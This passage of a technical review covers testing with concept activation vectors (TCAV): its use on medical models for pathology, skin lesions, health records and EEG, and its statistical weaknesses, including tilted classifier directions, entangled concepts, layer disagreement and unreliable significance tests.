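Breast tumours can carry three markers that guide treatment: the oestrogen receptor (ER), the progesterone receptor (PR) and a growth-factor receptor called HER2. Laboratories normally use a separate stain to detect each one. In *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning*, Gamble, Jaroensri and colleagues (2021) trained a network for each marker to predict whether it was present from tissue with only a routine stain. On small patches, the networks reached an AUC of 0.94 for ER, 0.94 for PR and 0.81 for HER2. The AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

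Gamble and colleagues chose six concepts with the help of breast pathologists: high-grade cancer, low-grade cancer, lobular cancer, cancer still confined to the milk ducts, scar-like changes in the tissue around a tumour, and immune cells inside the tumour. Each concept set had at least 100 patches from regions that pathologists had marked, and the concepts together drew on 45 slides. The counterexamples were random patches of tissue. The TCAV scores linked the concepts to the predictions as follows:

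| Marker | Linked to a positive prediction | Linked to a negative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ER | Low-grade cancer | Immune cells in the tumour |
| PR | Low-grade, lobular and duct-confined cancer; scar-like changes | High-grade cancer |
| HER2 | None reported | Low-grade and lobular cancer |

Pathologists already knew of several of these links. Gamble and colleagues also checked them with two other methods. They grouped similar patches into 25 clusters and asked five pathologists, who did not know the predictions, to describe each cluster. Some clusters that the networks predicted to be negative for all three markers contained higher-grade tumours with inflammatory cells, which fits the TCAV results. Saliency maps for ER-positive and PR-positive predictions highlighted low-grade tumour and the lines of cells typical of lobular cancer.

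The clusters also showed that the networks mostly classified patches from mucus-producing tumours as negative for ER and PR, whereas earlier studies had found such tumours to be mostly positive. TCAV had missed this problem because it can only test concepts that someone has defined, and none of the six concepts was about mucus.

Dermatologists already have terms for the features of moles and melanomas, so skin lesions are a natural subject for TCAV. In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers using Concept Activation Vectors*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) used criteria such as irregular streaks and a blue-whitish veil as concepts. They analysed an existing network that distinguishes ordinary moles, melanomas and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths. They took their concept examples, photographs of whole lesions, from two annotated collections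 and checked the results against the medical literature. In the larger collection, with 823 usable images, signs of melanoma raised the melanoma logit and lowered the mole logit, while regular patterns had the opposite effect. In the smaller collection, with 200 images, many concept classifiers did little better than chance, and the researchers excluded those with an accuracy below 55%.

TCAV results can agree with the textbook even if the network doesn't use the concepts being tested. If most of the photographs with irregular streaks show melanomas, the linear classifier can separate them from the others by any feature of melanoma, and moving along the CAV will raise the melanoma logit whether or not the network uses streaks. Nearly all the concepts affected the seborrhoeic keratosis class in the same direction as melanoma, which gives some reason to suspect that many of the CAVs simply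 point away from ordinary moles. Lucieri and colleagues offer another explanation, that seborrhoeic keratoses contain some of the same structures as melanomas.

In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, the polyp concept scored 1 for abnormal images and 0 for normal ones. But the concept overlapped completely with the class, since every abnormal image in the test set contained a polyp and no normal image did. Medical instruments appeared in both kinds of image and had no significant effect, which is a more informative result.

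### Health records

Concepts are harder to define in hospital records, where a condition shows up as a change in many measurements over hours or days. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) studied a recurrent neural network that predicted acute kidney injury 48 hours ahead, using records of 47,296 critical-care patients with 70,770 features. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step, updating an internal state. Each concept example was a stretch of one patient's stay. The concepts were kidney injury itself, painkillers that can harm the kidneys, antibiotics as a sign of bacterial infection, and sex.

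Mincu and colleagues chose counterexample patients who resembled the concept patients in age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to injury and death in hospital. For the painkiller concept, they chose patients who later developed kidney injury for both groups, so that the CAV would not simply point towards that outcome.

They first tested the method on artificial data, where they knew the right answer. Each of two hidden concepts changed five of the ten measurements and determined one of two labels. For each label, the sensitivities to the unrelated concept stayed close to zero. For the hospital data, they shuffled the concept labels 1,000 times and kept a CAV only if its classifier clearly beat those fitted to shuffled labels. A clinician also assessed the concepts and results.

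Mincu and colleagues found that kidney injury had a positive influence at every time point they examined, as expected, because the concept was almost the same as the prediction target. Painkillers had a small and unclear influence. Antibiotics affected the predictions, although the classifiers for that concept were only 61–65% accurate. For sex, no classifier did better than the shuffled-label baseline. The researchers did not conclude that the model ignored sex, since the patients may have been too varied or the time window badly chosen.

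They also ranked individual features by two attribution methods, deletion and gradients. The two top-15 lists shared little besides blood urea and creatinine. These two markers measure kidney function, so they indicate that an injury is under way without suggesting how a doctor could prevent it. Concepts such as a harmful drug or an infection are closer to something a doctor can act on.

### Brain recordings

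An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (*Concept-Based Explainability for an EEG Transformer Model*, 2023) used a network that others had pre-trained on unlabelled recordings, much as single-cell foundation models are pre-trained. They fine-tuned it for two tasks, detecting seizures and telling left-fist movements from right-fist ones. Some concepts came from events that experts had labelled, such as epileptic discharges. For others, the researchers estimated which brain area was unusually active or inactive in a given frequency band, and used four-second windows as examples.

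Madsen and colleagues could check their results against basic anatomy, because the right side of the brain controls the left hand. For "left fist", unusual activity in the right sensory and motor areas had a positive influence in all five layers tested. The same areas on the left had a negative influence or none, and the primary visual cortex had none on either side. This check is stronger than general agreement with a textbook, because the expected results are opposite for two concepts that differ only in the side of the brain. For seizures, two kinds of repeated epileptic discharge scored high in nearly every layer.

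Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*, studied a network that separates normal from abnormal EEGs with 85% accuracy. The one-minute windows that Madsen and colleagues used for epileptic events can contain several kinds of event, so Brenner, Knispel and colleagues cut their examples to fit each event. They repeated the analysis with concept examples from 45 patients at their own hospital. With both sets of examples, sharp spikes typical of epilepsy had a significant score in all four layers tested, while eye movements and recording artefacts mostly did not.

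Brenner and colleagues needed no labels for the frequency-band concepts. They represented each band both by filtering real recordings and by generating artificial waves. Both versions gave significant scores for slow waves, which can be a sign of abnormality in someone who is awake. The concepts for age and sex worked less well. The scores suggested that age had an influence, but the linear classifiers could hardly tell the age groups apart, so the CAVs may not have represented age. Brenner and colleagues recommend checking this first, using shuffled labels as in the health-record study.

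### Do the scores hold on new data?

Medical models often lose accuracy on images from another hospital, where the cameras and settings differ. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues (2025) asked whether TCAV scores also change. They trained 48 skin-lesion models, 16 on each of three datasets, and computed scores for eight dermatological concepts on images from all three. They averaged the scores over groups of concepts and reversed those that should be low according to the textbook, so that 1 always meant full agreement with it.

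The choice of test images made little difference. For models trained on the same dataset, the median summary score differed by 0.022 on average between test datasets, and by 0.054 at most. Some individual models varied more, by up to 0.238. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that TCAV can be used on new datasets without extra precautions.

That conclusion is too broad for the design. All the CAVs came from one annotated collection, so only the class images changed between datasets. The study did not test concept examples from another hospital. The layer used for the scores also came right after the last convolutional layer, where the rest of a network can be almost linear. If it was almost linear here, scores would agree across datasets whatever the concept. The training data mattered more, since models trained on one of the three datasets had consistently lower scores. Stable scores can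 also be a drawback, because scores that stay the same when a model becomes less accurate at a new hospital can't be used to detect the problem.

### Use in 2026

Researchers have applied TCAV to many kinds of medical data, but it has not become a routine tool. *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* describes nine concept sets for a model that detects a weakly pumping heart. Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies of AI for tissue images in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* and concluded that TCAV "remains largely research-focused". They attribute the limited use of concept-based methods to the cost of expert annotations and to disagreement between the experts. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests a similar reason for medical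 imaging as a whole, namely that users have to supply the examples.

Clinical demand for explainability is also limited. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts who considered performance and generalisability essential for AI-based markers, but explainability only advisable. For TCAV, their review recommends testing several concept sets in several layers, taking examples from different hospitals and scanners, and including control concepts that should have no effect. Few of the tissue-image studies it covers checked whether their explanations held across institutions.

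Researchers have begun to use concept directions in much larger medical models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Linear classifiers detected 17 findings in its activations for chest X-rays, with a mean AUC of 0.87 on held-out data, and 24 findings for bones and joints, with a mean of 0.90. The report cautions that these results do not show that the model uses the findings in its answers.

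*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also measures whether a model uses a concept, by computing sensitivities as TCAV does. To avoid the cost of expert annotation, it has a second AI model label the images, which makes it possible to test tens of thousands of concepts. However, any systematic mistake in those labels becomes part of the concept direction.

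## Whether the fitted direction represents the concept

A concept direction can be wrong even when every example is labeled correctly. TCAV fits a linear classifier to find the direction in activation space that best separates concept examples from counterexamples, then treats a step along that direction as adding more of the concept. But adding the concept may change the activations in a different direction, and noise shared by two activations is enough to cause this difference.

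### Separating examples and adding the concept

Take a layer with two activations:

a₁ = c + n

a₂ = n

Here c is 1 when the input contains the concept and 0 when it doesn't, and n is noise unrelated to the concept. Adding the concept raises a₁ by 1 and leaves a₂ unchanged, so the concept's direction is (1, 0). A classifier that used only a₁ would make mistakes when the noise was large. Subtracting a₂ removes the noise, because a₁ − a₂ = c, so the best separating direction is (1, −1). This direction classifies every example correctly but is 45 degrees away from the concept's direction.

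Suppose that a class logit depends on a₂ alone, h = a₂. The concept can't affect this logit, and the sensitivity along (1, 0) is zero. The classifier CAV, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, −0.71). Its sensitivity is −0.71 for every input, as if the concept lowered the logit. If the logit were −a₂ instead, the same CAV would give a TCAV score of 1 to a concept with no effect.

The tilt can also give a real effect the wrong sign. With h = a₁ + 2a₂, adding the concept raises the logit by 1, but the sensitivity along the classifier CAV is again −0.71. The usual checks would not catch this, because accuracy on held-out examples is perfect and refitting with new counterexamples gives the same direction every time.

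In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) use the term "distractor" for anything in the activations unrelated to the concept label, including other concepts and random noise. They took the idea from neuroimaging, where researchers had already found that the weights of a linear classifier reflect distractors as well as the signal. In a two-dimensional test, they built a linear model that ignored the concept and then rotated the direction of the distractor. The sensitivity along the classifier CAV should have stayed at zero, but it rose and fell with the rotation.

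Differences in scale between activations cause a similar problem. Suppose a concept moves two activations equally and logistic regression gives them weights of (1, 1). If the first activation is multiplied by 10, the concept moves the activations by (10, 1). Without a penalty on large weights, the regression then fits weights of (0.1, 1), which give the same predictions as before. The CAV and the concept's direction coincided before the change but are now 79 degrees apart. Putting all activations on one scale before fitting reduces the problem, but according to Pahde and colleagues most users skip this step.

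### Averages instead of boundaries

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average activation of the counterexamples, m₋, from the average activation of the concept examples, m₊. In the noise example, n averages out as the sets grow, and the difference approaches (1, 0). With 50 examples in each set and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the difference is typically off by about 0.2 in each coordinate. Larger sets reduce this error but not the classifier's tilt.

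Pahde and colleagues arrive at the same vector by turning the regression around. A classifier predicts the label t from the activations. Their pattern CAV comes from predicting each activation from the label, and its entries are the slopes of those regressions:

pattern CAV = cov(a, t) / var(t)

If the label is 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest, the covariance is p(1 − p)(m₊ − m₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so their ratio is the difference of means, m₊ − m₋. The covariance formula also works for graded labels, such as the dose of a drug.

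*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the average of all the examples from the average of the concept examples. If p is the fraction of examples that show the concept, and m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the examples with and without it, the overall average is pm₊ + (1 − p)m₋. The subtraction then gives (1 − p)(m₊ − m₋), which points in the same direction as m₊ − m₋ but is shorter. FastCAV, the difference of means and the pattern CAV for yes-or-no labels are identical once scaled to length 1.

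In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) point out this equivalence and connect it to ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty λ on large weights. As the penalty grows, the ridge direction approaches the difference of means. The table gives each formula before scaling, where Σ is the covariance of the activations within the two groups and I is the identity matrix. The last column applies each formula to the noise example, with noise of variance 1 and sets of equal size.

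| Method | Formula | Noise example |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | (Σ + λI)⁻¹(m₊ − m₋) | (1 + λ, −1) |
| Difference of means | m₊ − m₋ | (1, 0) |
| Pattern CAV | cov(a, t) / var(t) | (1, 0) |
| FastCAV | m₊ − average of all examples | (0.5, 0) |

The ridge entry gives only a direction, which is 45 degrees from the concept's direction when λ is close to zero, 27 degrees at λ = 1 and 6 degrees at λ = 9. At λ = 9 the sensitivity of h = a₁ + 2a₂ has the right sign again, but the sensitivity of h = a₂ stays negative at any finite penalty. Because TCAV counts only signs, even a slight tilt can determine the score of a concept that has no effect. In the same paper, Schnoor and colleagues show that someone who can tamper with the CAV can push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1.

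### Speed and agreement in real networks

Averages are also quick to compute, which was the main reason for developing FastCAV. Schmalwasser and colleagues compared it with support vector machines on eight image networks, using 60 concept images and 60 random ones for each fit. FastCAV was 46.4 times faster on average and 63.6 times faster at most. In a late layer of ResNet-50 with 100,352 activations, fitting one CAV took 0.3 seconds instead of 13.8. For a network whose layers averaged nearly 1.9 million activations, the support vector machines had not finished after four days. FastCAV's directions were about as accurate on held-out images and varied less between refits.

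The two methods found similar but not identical directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the agreement by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The mean for each network was between 0.81 and 0.90 across all layers tested, and between 0.68 and 0.89 in the last layer before the classification. These values are high for spaces with so many dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. But the two directions in the noise example have a cosine similarity of 0.71 and lead to opposite conclusions about h = a₁ + 2a₂, so agreement at this level doesn't guarantee the same TCAV score. The scores did mostly agree in the examples that Schmalwasser and colleagues checked. For instance, both methods ranked polka dots and stripes above zigzags for the class "ladybug".

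If the activations of each set follow a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction, FastCAV gives the same direction as Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical method for separating two groups. A support vector machine gives Fisher's direction for its support vectors, the examples on or inside its margin. In the layers that Schmalwasser and colleagues examined, 52–88% of the concept examples and 79–100% of the random ones were support vectors, so in theory FastCAV and the support vector machine should give similar directions when the distributions have this shape. Noise that several activations share makes the widths unequal, so the choice of method matters most in layers where activations vary together for reasons unrelated to the concept.

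Testing which direction is better in a real network requires pairs of images that differ only in the concept. Pahde and colleagues made such pairs by adding timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightening X-rays of children's hands and generating artificial birds with interchangeable parts. They took the change in activations within each pair as the true direction. Pattern CAVs were closer to this direction than CAVs from support vector machines in all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16 and on all three datasets. The support vector machines separated the examples better, as the noise example would suggest.

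Pahde and colleagues' test of TCAV scores is less convincing. Each class of bird had one defining part, such as the wings, and the other parts varied at random, so a network had to use the defining part. They measured how far the TCAV score was from 0.5. Pattern CAVs reached the maximum distance in all three networks, while classifier CAVs fell short in two. However, this measure treats a score of 0 the same as a score of 1, although the defining part should raise the logit. The scores also came from the last convolutional layer, where a CAV can score only 0 or 1 if the rest of the network is linear. This may explain why every method reached the maximum distance on ResNet-18.

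In a further experiment, Pahde and colleagues fine-tuned networks that had learned to associate timestamps with melanoma, adding a penalty for sensitivity along the timestamp's CAV. In VGG16, the share of the prediction that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with a pattern CAV, but only to 54% with the best classifier CAV. This is good evidence that the pattern CAV captured more of what the network used. In two other networks, the share fell by only two or three percentage points with pattern CAVs and hardly at all with classifier CAVs. Pahde and colleagues still recommend classifiers for deciding whether an input contains a concept.

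### Features that accompany the concept

Averaging removes noise that is unrelated to the concept, but not the effect of features that tend to occur with the concept. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compare methods, some of which use pattern CAVs, for correcting networks that rely on misleading features. They argue that all the examples for such a CAV should come from a single class. Otherwise, if the misleading feature is more common in one class, the vector mixes the direction of that feature with the direction of the features that define the class.

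Suppose that a ruler in a photograph raises a₁ by 1 and a melanoma raises a₂ by 1. If 90% of the photographs with rulers show melanomas and 10% of those without rulers do, the difference of means for "ruler" is (1, 0.8). A logit that depends only on the melanoma would then seem to respond strongly to rulers. If all the photographs, with and without rulers, show melanomas, the difference is (1, 0), which correctly represents the ruler alone.

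A classifier does better here. If each activation also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, Fisher's discriminant gives a direction of about (1, 0.08), because a₂ adds little information about rulers once a₁ is known. Neither method is safer in general, because shared noise tilts the classifier CAV and correlated labels tilt the difference of means.

Choosing all the examples from one class works only if the class includes some that have the concept and some that lack it. Mincu and colleagues applied the same principle to the painkiller concept in health records. In single-cell data, a batch effect could be a confounder, like the melanoma, if all the treated cells were processed together.

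### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a single direction can represent a concept. Crabbé and van der Schaar give a counterexample in which a layer places tigers in a cluster at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one animal from the rest, so the network can classify them all. The layer also keeps striped and unstriped animals in different clusters, but no straight line has tigers and zebras on one side and lions and cows on the other, so a linear classifier can't find stripes. The difference of means fails too, because both groups average (0, 0).

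Crabbé and van der Schaar replace the direction with a concept activation region. A kernel function κ measures how close two activations are. For any point h in the layer, they average its closeness to the concept examples and subtract its average closeness to the counterexamples:

ρ(h) = mean of κ(h, concept example) − mean of κ(h, counterexample)

The concept dominates in the region where ρ is positive. In practice, the boundary comes from a support vector machine with the same kernel, which is faster when there are many examples. The region can be curved or consist of several separate pieces, such as one around the tigers and one around the zebras.

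"Concept Activation Regions" tests its method on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and 200 species of bird. Each concept had 200 examples and 200 counterexamples. The regions identified concepts in new inputs more accurately than linear classifiers did, especially in later layers. These layers have fewer dimensions, which makes it harder for a flat boundary to separate hundreds of points.

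Crabbé and van der Schaar also compared TCAR and TCAV scores with the share of a class's inputs that people had labelled as showing the concept. TCAR, the share of the class's inputs that lie in the region, had a correlation with the human labels of 1.00 for digits, 0.99 for heartbeats and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They conclude that TCAR is more faithful, and cite high TCAV scores for yellow wings in American crows, which are black. But the human labels record how often a concept is present, which TCAR measures and TCAV does not, so a high TCAV score for yellow wings does not imply that crows have them. The comparison shows that TCAR detects concepts well, but does not show which method better describes their influence.

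The main drawback of using a region is that it has no single direction. A curved boundary has a different normal at every point, so TCAV's sensitivity has no direct equivalent, and TCAR doesn't use the class logit. High accuracy from a more flexible classifier is weaker evidence that the network represents the concept in a form it can easily use. The user must also choose the kernel and its width.

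In return, an analyst can apply feature attribution to ρ to find which input features place an example in the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar did this for a network that predicts death from prostate cancer, trained on data from a cohort of 171,942 men. Their concepts were the five grades that doctors assign to such tumours, although the grade was not an input to the network. The concept classifiers used a linear kernel and were 90–100% accurate, so a flat boundary was enough for this network. The most important features were the two tissue scores from which doctors calculate the grade.

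### A dataset with known concepts

Nicolson and colleagues built a synthetic dataset, Elements, to find out when CAVs mislead. Each image contains four shapes that vary in colour, texture, size, brightness and position. Each class is a combination of two or three concepts, such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several classes. Every combination has a class, so a network can reach high accuracy only by using the concepts as the class definitions require. A small convolutional network reached 99.98% on held-out images, so the researchers knew which concepts should raise each logit. They repeated many of the tests on ResNet-50 with ordinary photographs.

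The first tests compared CAVs for the same concept in different layers. Let f be the part of the network between two layers. Nicolson and colleagues call two vectors consistent if adding v₁ in the earlier layer always has the same effect as adding v₂ in the later one:

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂ for every activation a

A single rectified linear unit shows why this fails. Adding 1 to an input of 2 raises the output by 1, but adding 1 to an input of −3 does not change the output, so no fixed v₂ fits both cases. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, for a smooth f, consistent vectors exist only if f is linear apart from a component that repeats exactly with every step of v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. In ResNet-50, the CAVs for stripes in two neighbouring layers matched better than random CAVs did, but even a vector optimised to match left some error. The researchers suggest the layers represent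 different aspects of stripes.

TCAV scores can also differ between layers. For the class "solid red squares" in Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although linear classifiers detected shapes with at least 93% accuracy in both. To measure how common such disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues took the share q of layers in which a concept scored higher than random CAVs and computed |2q − 1|, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the influence and 0 if they are evenly split. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ResNet-50. Layers were evenly split in only 5.5% of cases for Elements and 2.1% for ResNet-50, but 23% and 14% of cases scored 0.5 or less, which means that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

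### Entangled concepts

A CAV can represent more than its label suggests. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When every combination of colour and shape was equally common, the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" had no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, the similarity was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, the two CAVs were almost the same. CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often had negative similarity, so a CAV for "red" also partly represented "not blue" and "not green".

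This entanglement changed the TCAV scores for "striped triangles". When all combinations were equally common, only stripes and triangles scored high across several layers. When only triangles could be red, red scored high too. The network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so Nicolson and colleagues consider it unlikely that it used colour. They attribute red's high score to the overlap between the CAVs.

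However, a network could have treated red as an extra sign of a triangle and still made no mistakes, because every red shape in this version was a triangle. Testing the network on red striped squares, which it had never seen, would show whether it did.

Better counterexamples could remove some of the overlap. If the counterexamples for "red" were blue and green triangles, the shape would largely cancel out, as in a relative CAV. This is possible when every red shape is a triangle but some triangles are other colors. If every triangle is also red, no choice of examples from the dataset can separate the concepts, and switching to a pattern CAV doesn't help.

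### Position in the image

A convolutional layer keeps a grid of positions, so a CAV can also encode where a concept appears. Nicolson and colleagues reshaped the CAV to match the grid and computed the length of the vector at each position. If the lengths are much larger at some positions than at others, the CAV depends mainly on those parts of the image. The average lengths were uniform when the concept examples were spread evenly across the image, but the CAV was concentrated on the left when red shapes appeared only there.

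Training separate CAVs for a concept in different positions can show whether a network responds to it equally wherever it appears. The researchers trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made one CAV for stripes on the left and another for stripes on the right. For that class, the left-stripes CAV had high TCAV scores, while the right-stripes CAV often scored no differently from random CAVs.

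### Recommendations and a melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues recommend three checks in addition to accuracy and statistical significance:

- Fit CAVs in several layers and see whether the scores agree.
- Compare the CAVs of related concepts to see whether their similarities make sense, and remember that a high score may come from an entangled concept.
- For image networks, plot how much of the CAV lies at each position.

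They tested the checks on a ResNet-50 that they had fine-tuned to recognise melanoma, with an AUC of 0.91. The concepts were clinical signs, such as regular and irregular blood vessels, and three features that should be irrelevant: dark corners, dark borders and rulers. Each concept set had 70 images.

With random counterexamples, the classifiers for the clinical signs were only 50–65% accurate. Using images without the sign as counterexamples raised accuracy to 60–75%. Many of the TCAV scores were consistent across layers and with medical knowledge, since irregular signs scored high for melanoma. But the CAV for regular vessels was more similar to the one for irregular vessels than to any other, although the two signs have opposite meanings. The researchers attribute this to the shared counterexamples and conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful scores.

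The similarity may also have a simpler explanation, because comparing either regular or irregular vessels with images that have no vessels produces a CAV that partly represents the presence of vessels. A relative CAV between regular and irregular vessels would address the clinical question more directly, if its classifier were accurate enough. Nicolson and colleagues list the skin-lesion study by Lucieri and colleagues among those that could have benefited from these checks.

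The classifiers for the irrelevant features were 80–90% accurate. The CAV for dark borders was concentrated at the top of the image, suggesting that the examples were lopsided. Randomly flipping the images improved the accuracy for all three features and made more of the scores significant, but the CAV for dark borders remained uneven. There was weak evidence that dark corners influenced the network. Rulers appeared to raise the melanoma logit in one layer and lower it in a later one. The ruler classifiers in the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the researchers had no reason to trust one result over the other.

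## How much the score depends on samples and layers

Two analysts can run TCAV on the same network, concept and class and get different scores, because the score also depends on the samples and settings used to compute it. Wenkmann and Garreau give the example of a score of 0.7 in one run, which would indicate a positive influence, and 0.5 in another, which would indicate no consistent influence.

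### Sources of randomness

A TCAV score depends on the concept examples, the counterexamples and the class inputs chosen, and on how the linear classifier was trained, so different choices or another training run could change it.

Using a limited number of class inputs adds sampling error to the score. Suppose a step along the CAV raises the logit for 60% of all the zebra photographs an analyst could have used. With 100 independent photographs, the standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.05. Refitting the CAV does not reveal this error if the analyst uses the same photographs to compute the score each time.

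The error from the examples has a simple form when the CAV is a difference of means. Schnoor and colleagues derive its covariance, which gives the following variance along any one direction:

variance = σ₊²/n₊ + σ₋²/n₋

Here σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances of the concept examples and the counterexamples along that direction, and n₊ and n₋ are the sizes of the two sets. If both variances equal σ², 50 examples of each kind give a variance of 0.04σ². Using 500 counterexamples lowers it to 0.022σ², but even an unlimited number would leave the 0.02σ² that comes from the 50 concept examples. Larger concept sets made the vector more stable in Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, but they warn that a large set can still represent the concept poorly.

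The effect of training depends on the software. Wenkmann and Garreau used logistic regressions on a network that predicts income and found that the random starting point made almost no difference. A stronger penalty on large weights made the CAV steadier, and rescaling the activations changed how much the sensitivities varied.

### Adding counterexamples

Wenkmann and Garreau asked what happens as the number of random counterexamples, N, grows while the concept set stays fixed. Their main theorem covers logistic regression and makes four assumptions:

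- Random activations surround the average concept activation on every side.
- The classifier's intercept falls at a steady rate that offsets the growing imbalance between the two sets.
- The fitted vector v approaches a fixed limit, v∞.
- Extremely large activations are rare.

Under these assumptions, √N(v − v∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero. The variance of the CAV, summed over its entries, therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, and so does the variance of each input's sensitivity. The third assumption already includes the convergence of the CAV, so the theorem is about how fast it converges.

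Wenkmann and Garreau tested this on images, tables, text and models that combine images with text. They used 10 to 300 counterexamples, fitted 50 CAVs at each size and summarised the variance with a curve of the form a/N + b. These are their curves for one middle layer of ResNet-50:

| Method | Fitted variance | At N = 10 | At N = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.100 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
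| Support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | 7.24/N + 0.011 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

They conclude that variance falls roughly as 1/N for every method. Thirty times as many counterexamples should then cut the variance by a factor of 30. In the curves, it falls by a factor of 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the support vector machine. The original TCAV code trains the support vector machine on the examples in random order, which may explain why so much variance remains.

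### Why a steady vector can give an unsteady score

The score counts signs, and a sign can flip however precisely one knows the vector. Suppose the sensitivity of one input varies between refits around a mean of μ with a standard deviation of σ/√N. The probability that it is positive is

P(S > 0) = Φ(√N μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If μ is 0.1σ, this probability is 0.69 with 25 counterexamples, 0.84 with 100 and 0.98 with 400. If μ is zero, it stays at 0.5 for any N.

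In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, while the variance of the CAV kept falling. They explain this surprising result by "borderline points", which are inputs with sensitivities at or near zero. The signs of these sensitivities tend to flip together because the inputs share one CAV, so the flips do not average out. At a layer followed only by linear steps, every input has the same sensitivity, so the score jumps between 0 and 1.

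Strictly, the variance stays above zero as more counterexamples are added only if some inputs have a limiting sensitivity of exactly zero. For any other input, the sign of the sensitivity stops changing once there are enough counterexamples. The variance also depends on the method used to find the concept vector. In one layer of a text classifier, the fitted curve for the score's standard deviation levelled off at 0.19 with support vector machines but fell almost to zero with the difference of means. Borderline inputs therefore probably don't fully explain the remaining variance.

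When the number of counterexamples is fixed, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend using them all in one difference of means if the goal is a stable vector, for example to correct a bias in the network. If the goal is a stable score, they recommend dividing the counterexamples among several runs and averaging the scores, because the variance of an average of s independent runs is 1/s times that of one run.

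### Significance and the number of refits

The original significance test becomes easier to pass as the number of refits grows. A mean score of 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives a t of 1.1 after 30 refits, 2.0 after 100 and 4.5 after 500. The effect is equally small each time, so an analyst can make it significant by running more refits.

More refits do not add evidence about the concept either, because they all share one concept set. Suppose the concept set is 50 random photographs, and each refit computes a difference-of-means CAV using 50 fresh counterexamples, at a layer where the rest of the network is linear. By chance, the average of the 50 fixed photographs lies slightly to one side of the overall average along the class gradient. If z is this offset divided by the standard deviation that the fresh counterexamples add, a share Φ(z) of the refits gives a score of 1, and the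 others give 0.

The offset and the added noise have the same spread because both come from sets of 50. As a result, z is a standard normal variable, and Φ(z) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With 500 refits and a threshold of 0.025, the t-test is significant whenever the average score differs from 0.5 by more than about 0.05, so about 90% of these meaningless concepts would pass.

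Nicolson and colleagues instead use Welch's t-test, which compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs:

t = (T₁ − T₀) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

T₁, s₁ and n₁ are the mean, standard deviation and number of the concept's scores, and T₀, s₀ and n₀ are those of the random CAVs. The formula accounts for the spread of the random scores but assumes that the refits are independent. Suppose the example had 30 concept CAVs and 30 random CAVs, with each random CAV fitted to two fresh sets. At a threshold of 0.01, nearly 40% of the meaningless concepts would pass. A fairer baseline would treat random sets like the concept set. The analyst would keep each random set fixed through its own series of refits and average its scores, then count how often a random set's average is as far from neutral as the concept's.

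A permutation test also accounts for the choice of concept examples. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* proposes shuffling the labels of the concept examples and counterexamples, refitting the classifier and recording the score, typically 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least as far from neutral as the real score.

The paper tested this on GoogLeNet with two pairs that seemed unrelated, colour for the class "apron" and texture for "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test gave a significant result in every case. RCAV, the paper's finite-step method, uses the permutation test. Its rate of significant results was 5% for aprons and 13% for sharks, and 0% for both after a correction for multiple tests. For sharks, the paper also combined each way of measuring sensitivity with each test, without the correction:

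| Test | RCAV's finite step | TCAV's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Comparison with uniformly random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

Both changes lowered TCAV's false positive rate, but the rate stayed high when only the test was improved. These results count as false positives only if the network ignores texture when it recognises sharks, which nobody has established.

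No concept can pass the permutation test at a layer followed only by linear steps. Every CAV there scores 0 or 1, so every shuffled score is as far from neutral as the real one, and the p-value is always 1. Comparing the sizes of the sensitivities instead of the scores avoids this problem.

### A gradual count

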